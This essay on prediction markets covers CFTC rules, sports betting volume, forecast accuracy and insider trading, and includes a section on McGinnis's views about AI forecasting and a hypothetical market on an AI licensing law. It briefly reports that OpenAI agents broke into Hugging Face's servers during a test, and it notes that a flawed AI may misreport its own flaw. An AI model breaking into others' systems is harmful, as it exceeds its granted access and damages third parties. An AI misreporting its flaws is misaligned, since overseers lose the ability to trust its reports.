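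The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, which takes effect 60 days after publication. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract now involves a listed activity only if its payout depends on an event within that activity, and even then the agency must weigh the public interest before blocking it. A separate rule of November 23 replaced nine years of no-action letters on trade reporting. Tupikova (2026) notes in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities. McGinnis had written that nobody would invest heavily without a firmer legal foundation than a no-action letter, and registered exchanges now have that foundation.

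State law remains the main threat to prediction markets. Minnesota banned them in 2026, but in July a federal judge halted the ban with a preliminary injunction, finding that federal law overrides it. Reason reported the ruling as a sign that other states' efforts might be illegal too, though the injunction lasts only while the case continues. The CFTC has sided with the exchanges. VitalLaw's *CFTC* describes the agency's position in October 2026 that a sports contract on an exchange is a swap but a bet with a sportsbook is not. The agency distinguishes the two, which look much the same to a customer, because a sportsbook sets its own odds while traders on an exchange set the price by dealing with one another.

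The dispute is awkward for McGinnis, who wants to leave policy to the states so that researchers can compare the results. Minnesota's ban could have shown whether prediction markets increase problem gambling. He could answer that people everywhere learn from the prices, so a state that bars its residents from trading makes the forecast slightly worse for the whole country. That is a good argument for a national market in inflation contracts, but a weak one for football.

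### What people bet on

Futrelle (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, cites monthly trading of $1.2 billion in early 2025 and more than $20 billion in January 2026. Monthly trading reached $52.7 billion in June, during the men's soccer World Cup, according to Fintech Brainfood, and Kalshi and its rival Polymarket handled 91% of the quarter's volume. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, put the market at $120.7 billion a month by November. These totals often count each contract at its full $1 payout, so they overstate what traders paid.

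Most of the growth came from sports. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that sports made up 81% of monthly volume at Kalshi and 37% at Polymarket, whose other markets included a $686,000 one on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. The CFTC counted about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), a longtime optimist about these markets concedes that few of the bets concern useful questions. In Columbia Law School's *Betting on the Future* (2026), Michelle Nicole Diamond said that in theory people trade because the forecasts are accurate, but "I think the real reason is, it's fun."

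Trading volume somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. A bet on a game pays out within hours, so a trader can stake the same $100 many times in a month, but could stake it only once on a five-year contract on air deaths. A small share of a huge market can also be larger than an entire small market. Kalshi's contracts on interest rates and inflation have attracted enough trading for economists at the Federal Reserve to study them.

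But McGinnis had asked for harder forecasts, such as what inflation would be with and without a particular bill. Legal permission has not made these conditional markets a noticeable part of the business. PredictIt's amended letter explicitly allows contracts on the passage of bills and the adoption of regulations. These contracts help companies prepare for new rules but don't help legislators judge whether the rules will work.

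The outcome fits McGinnis's 2013 book better than his 2022 essay. In the book he expected operators to list what people enjoy betting on, and asked the government to subsidize markets on other subjects. In the essay he blamed the CFTC for the shortage of markets on taxes, antitrust and labor law, and didn't mention a subsidy. Investors did put in a great deal of money once the law became friendlier, including $1.2 billion for Kalshi in a single quarter of 2026, but most of the business they were funding was sports. The essay is McGinnis's last known statement on prediction markets, so his view of the boom is unknown.

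### How accurate the prices are

The best evidence for the new markets concerns economic statistics. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright compared Kalshi's forecasts with those from surveys and older financial markets. They concluded that Kalshi's prices may give a better picture of the range of plausible outcomes. A survey usually yields a single expected figure for inflation, while contracts on different levels of inflation show how likely traders think each level is. This is useful to a central bank worried about an unlikely but damaging rise in consumer prices.

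Evidence from elections is less favorable. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, in *Prediction Markets?* (2025), examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, and such differences shouldn't last long if well-funded traders are looking for easy profits.

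This is the opposite of what McGinnis's argument about caps implies, since PredictIt had the tightest limits and the least money. But the sites listed different contracts, and a site that lists more close races will have a worse record even if its traders are equally good. The comparison therefore doesn't show that caps help, though it does show that much more money produced no obvious gain in accuracy.

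Critics often point to single misses, which are weaker evidence. A column in Jewish World Review faulted Polymarket for giving Ken Paxton an 83% chance in the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, when the count was very close. But 83% was his probability of winning, not his predicted share of the vote, so it is compatible with a close race. Forecasts of 83% should also fail about one time in six, and a critic would need many of them to tell whether they fail more often.

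### Traders who already know

Hours before María Corina Machado received the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, her odds of winning rose sharply on prediction markets. Norwegian officials suspected espionage, according to Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting on a Grim Future*. The same article describes a conference call on which Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, read out words such as "Bitcoin" and "staking" because people had bet $84,000 on what participants would say.

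Defenders of the markets reply that informed traders make prices accurate. The Nobel case supports them in a narrow sense, because whoever traded on the leak moved the price toward the truth. But the public learned the winner's name only a few hours early, which helped nobody plan anything, and the committee lost its secrecy. Outsiders also lose money to such traders, and if the outsiders leave, the market becomes thinner.

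The reply doesn't work at all for Armstrong, who decided the outcome while others were betting on it and was free to change his mind. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists worse cases, including manipulated temperature readings, threats to journalists and suspected insider trading on military operations. Interviewed in *What effects could insider trading have on prediction markets?* (Ciciora, 2026), the political scientist Brian Gaines warned of grave domestic and geopolitical risks.

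McGinnis's preferred markets are less exposed to some of these problems. No single person knows or controls inflation two years ahead. An official who secretly learns that an agency will adopt a safety rule gains little in a conditional market on how many people will die if the rule is adopted, because he still doesn't know the number of deaths. He could easily profit from a contract on whether the agency adopts the rule, which is the kind PredictIt may now list.

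### Whether the money is necessary

Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, objects to more than the scandals, because he thinks the markets can forecast without real money. In 2004 he, Justin Wolfers and two colleagues published *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, which compared a real-money site with a play-money site on 208 professional football games. Neither was clearly more accurate.

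An advantage of play money is that everyone starts with the same amount, so the traders with the most influence are those who have been right before. On a real-money site, a rich and overconfident newcomer can move the price on the first day. Pride and competition motivate traders who use play money. A government that used it would need no exemption from gambling law, so it could have tried McGinnis's markets on regulations in 2013 without waiting for the CFTC.

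Football is an easy test, though, because injuries and results are public and fans who play a free game already know a lot about the teams. Few people follow aviation rules for pleasure, and someone would have to spend days reading before making a useful forecast of their effects. Traders also have less reason to be careful with play money, and prices on Manifold were slow to recover from random trades. An agency could reduce these problems by letting forecasters trade in points and paying cash prizes to the most accurate. The agency would bear the cost, as it would with the subsidy McGinnis proposed, and forecasters would not have to risk their own money.

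## Forecasting and the governing of AI, 2010 to 2026

Some of the forecasters that might compete for an agency's prizes are now computer programs. McGinnis (2010) expected AI to be useful to governments in roughly this way. He argued in *Accelerating AI* that AI would help governments foresee the dangers and benefits of other new technologies, and that this was a reason to speed up AI's development.

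McGinnis begins with how slowly people notice the side effects of technology. When machines that used a lot of energy first spread, hardly anyone foresaw that they might warm the planet. He expected nanotechnology and biotechnology to change the world much faster, leaving governments less time to find out what was happening. Data was also piling up faster than people could analyze it. The American military already had more information from its drones than it could sort, and he thought the rest of government faced the same problem.

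McGinnis expected AI to draw many explanations from the data and keep whichever had the most support, whereas a social scientist normally thinks of an explanation first and then looks for data to test it. AI could also run simulations, changing some of the facts to see what would follow. It might then connect a policy with an effect that no person had thought to look for, and so act as "a fire alarm." He thought it would be enough for AI to identify a possible danger, estimate its likelihood and suggest responses, since the world is too random for precise predictions. Governments could then spend money on the worst risks first, and people would be less likely to block a useful invention out of misplaced fear.

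AI forecasts are least reliable as warnings when the danger comes from AI itself. A system with a dangerous flaw may also give wrong answers about that flaw, and the company that built it has a stake in the answer. McGinnis limited his claim to AI that "remains beneficent," but a government can't assume that a system will remain so.

### Bans and subsidies

McGinnis also thought nobody could stop AI. A country that gave up the research would leave a military advantage to its rivals, and inspectors couldn't enforce a treaty, since AI research "can be done in a garage." He therefore wanted the government to fund "friendly AI," meaning AI that won't decide on its own to harm people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, and the budget would start small.

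The leading companies now train their models in data centers that cost billions of dollars and that inspectors could find. That makes a treaty easier to enforce than McGinnis supposed, though perhaps only for a while. A reader of the online magazine Persuasion objected that superintelligence depends on finding the right learning algorithm and would need no more computing power than today's data centers have.

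McGinnis's point about rival states has held up better. Krishnamurthi (2026), in *It Can Kill Us All, So We Will Build It*, describes the fear that China would win the race if the United States paused, notes that other countries can reason the same way, and adds that a government might rationally want AI capable of great global harm as a deterrent, like nuclear weapons. There has been some talk of restraint among companies. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed signs in September that the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms agreed on moderating the pace, but found it unclear whether anything would change.

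The funding proposal reappeared in the AI chapter of *Accelerating Democracy*. *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates*, a review of the book, objected that McGinnis had taken the proposal from one small community, whose research was mostly mathematical logic and would produce no tools for analyzing policy. The review preferred machine learning, in which programs learn from data. It was right about which branch would produce useful tools. But it also judged machine learning much less likely to wipe out humanity, and the AI systems that now worry people came from that branch. McGinnis's broad definition of friendly AI would cover safety research on those systems too.

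In *America's Bet on AI*, McGinnis (2025) praised President Trump's executive orders for removing barriers to data centers and promoting exports of American AI. He wrote that capital markets could supply the money and that regulation was the obstacle. The essay doesn't mention friendly AI or prediction markets. He still disliked heavy regulation, but he no longer called for public money. Private investment weakens his case for subsidizing AI in general. It weakens the case for subsidizing safety research much less, because the benefits of that research go largely to people who don't pay for it. McGinnis had given the same reason for subsidizing information about policy.

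### How his dates have held up

In 2010 McGinnis wrote that computer hardware would probably match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, a date he took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Whether he was right depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain, and people betting on his forecast would first have had to agree on a number. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought that 10^15 operations per second were more likely than not to be enough, but gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15, a supercomputer had matched the brain in 2008, two years before McGinnis wrote, and a single Nvidia chip did so in 2022.

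He also reported an expectation that computers would generate testable hypotheses by 2020. That forecast was safe because Ross King and colleagues had already described a robot in 2009 that devised and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. A third forecast, that computers would be a million times more powerful in thirty years, requires power to double every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the other pace McGinnis mentioned, the increase is only about 33,000-fold. In *Technological Advancements and The Law* (2016), from the law school podcast Planet Lex, he said he was "not quite sure of the dates." The computer scientist Larry Birnbaum warned on the same program that the doubling might be ending.

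In 2025 he forecast that AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, would work competently for several hours at a time by 2026 or 2027, and for days or weeks by the end of the decade. By December 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he was, if anything, too cautious about programming.

Forecasts of broader abilities depend on the wording of the question. Suppose a survey asks experts when AI will outperform most professionals in every desk job, assuming that this happens during the century, and the median answer is 2047. The assumption makes the date earlier. Without it, an expert who sees a 20% chance that this won't happen during the century would name a later year as the point when it becomes more likely than not.

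A prediction market would have trouble improving on such a survey. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with an even chance of paying $1 in 21 years is worth about 22 cents today. Anyone who read that price as a 22% probability would think the event much less likely than the traders do.

### Rules that wait for a technology

In 2013 comments to the White House budget office, McGinnis treated forecasts of technology as part of ordinary regulation. He gave the example of plants that absorb large amounts of carbon, which the physicist Freeman Dyson considered a reasonable possibility. If such plants were coming soon, an agency might delay some limits on emissions. Experts disagree about what is coming, so he wanted prediction markets to test their claims.

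He also suggested that agencies write rules that change automatically when a stated advance arrives. Companies could then plan for the change, and the agency wouldn't have to repeat the rulemaking process. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues instead that the law must not chase technology. A self-updating rule partly meets this concern, because officials decide once and then leave the rule alone. But they have to describe the advance years ahead in words that will still make sense when it arrives. A rule that took effect "when a computer matches the brain" would have led to a lawsuit over what the phrase meant. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is easier to check, though a company with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model below it.

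On the podcast, McGinnis applied his market proposal directly to AI. A driver had recently died in a Tesla on autopilot, and McGinnis worried that people would notice such deaths and overlook the lives the technology saved. He suggested markets to forecast road deaths both if regulators banned autopilot and if they allowed it.

For catastrophes, which are a harder problem, McGinnis followed Richard Posner, who thought regulators could work with a range of probabilities when they didn't know the exact one. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and its chance each year is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, eliminating the risk is worth between $100 million and $1 billion a year. McGinnis thought agencies might have to take "quite radical action" against such small chances, and that the public would be more likely to support it after seeing that the agency had used the best available information.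 He counted on markets to produce a firm estimate of an unlikely event's probability.

Prediction markets may estimate the chances of very unlikely events badly. On an exchange that prices contracts in whole cents, the lowest price is 1 cent, ten times too high for a 1-in-1,000 chance. Smaller price steps would help, but a trader who corrects the price would still have to put up nearly a dollar to earn a fraction of a cent. An agency that justified a drastic rule with such a price would invite the distrust that McGinnis wanted to avoid.

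### Programs that forecast

AI has recently become able to forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on questions with answers a few months away. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters still led AI programs by about 20 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 61% chance and giving it 50%.

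McGinnis expected computing to make prediction markets more useful, and cheap AI forecasts could ease the shortage of informed traders. A program may be able to read the material on an aviation rule for a few dollars, so even a small subsidy could attract many such traders. They might not stay long, since the same programs can also be used to bet on football. *How Markets Price Reality* warns that AI may speed up the expansion of prediction markets by automating speculation.

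But an agency could also skip the market and ask the AI programs directly for their forecasts. Murphy (2024), in *Prediction markets as meta‐episteme*, calls AI and forecasting tournaments "epistemic cousins" of prediction markets, and these methods can replace one another. For a question that depends on public evidence, the average of ten programs' forecasts may be nearly as good as a market price and much cheaper.

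The average is more accurate when the programs make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the programs learned from similar text, averaging reduces it by only 18%. People who know something unpublished, such as an airline's mechanics, can add information that no program has. A market gives them a reason to reveal it, so human betting remains most useful where private knowledge matters.

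These contests also don't test the fire alarm of 2010, because the organizers write the questions and an alarm would have to detect a danger that nobody had asked about.

### A market on an AI law

The following example, which is not McGinnis's own, shows how his method might work for AI. Suppose Congress is considering a licensing law that would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

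An exchange could open two contracts, each paying 1 cent for every serious AI incident in the United States during 2029, up to $1. The first would apply if the bill becomes law by December 31, 2027, with its approval requirement intact, and the second would apply otherwise. The exchange would refund bets on the contract that doesn't apply. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's actions cause a death, at least $10 million in damage or a break-in at another organization's computers. An independent panel would publish the count on June 30, 2030, and the exchange would pay that day. If the first contract trades at 24 cents and the second at 30, traders expect six fewer incidents with the law, though part of the gap may reflect the circumstances in which Congress would pass it.

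In July 2026, as Krishnamurthi recounts, several of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The panel would have to say in advance whether such an attack counts as one incident or one per agent.

A licensing law would probably also require companies to report incidents, which could make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose there would be 40 incidents without the law and 30 with it. If the panel learns of half the incidents without the law but 90% with it, it will count 20 without the law and 27 with it. Traders who foresee this will correctly price the law's contract higher, even though the law prevents ten incidents. To reduce this distortion, the panel could count only deaths and other events that would become public anyway. But if these events average four a year, chance will often produce two or six. The count would also leave out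 the near misses that give the earliest warning.

Employees of AI laboratories would know about many near misses. Their bets could make the market price more accurate, but they could also profit by causing an incident or deciding whether to report one. Letting them bet only on low incident counts would remove the reward for causing incidents but would reward hiding them. A regulator could instead collect their forecasts confidentially and pay prizes for accuracy. The prizes would have to be small, because large ones would create the same temptations.

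The bets would also tie up money for up to three and a half years. At 4% interest a year, a trader would give up about $15 on every $100, so correcting a price that is 10% too low would lose her money. The exchange could remove this loss by paying interest on deposits, but skilled traders might still prefer questions that settle sooner.

The most serious difficulty is a catastrophe that kills everyone or leaves no exchange to pay the winners. If the law would cut the chance of such a disaster from 2% to 1% but would not change the number of lesser incidents, both contracts would trade at the same price, because traders care only about outcomes in which they can collect. The prices would not reflect the law's most important effect.

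One remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal was good for him only if he put the chance of doom above about 35%. Such a bet works between two people who trust each other, but on an exchange the person who pays first would need protection in case the other can't repay.

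Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed another remedy in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will estimate, so the organizers can pay them without waiting for the event. A government could use this method to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without a licensing law. But if both groups share a mistaken belief about AI, a forecaster who knows better will earn more by repeating the mistake.
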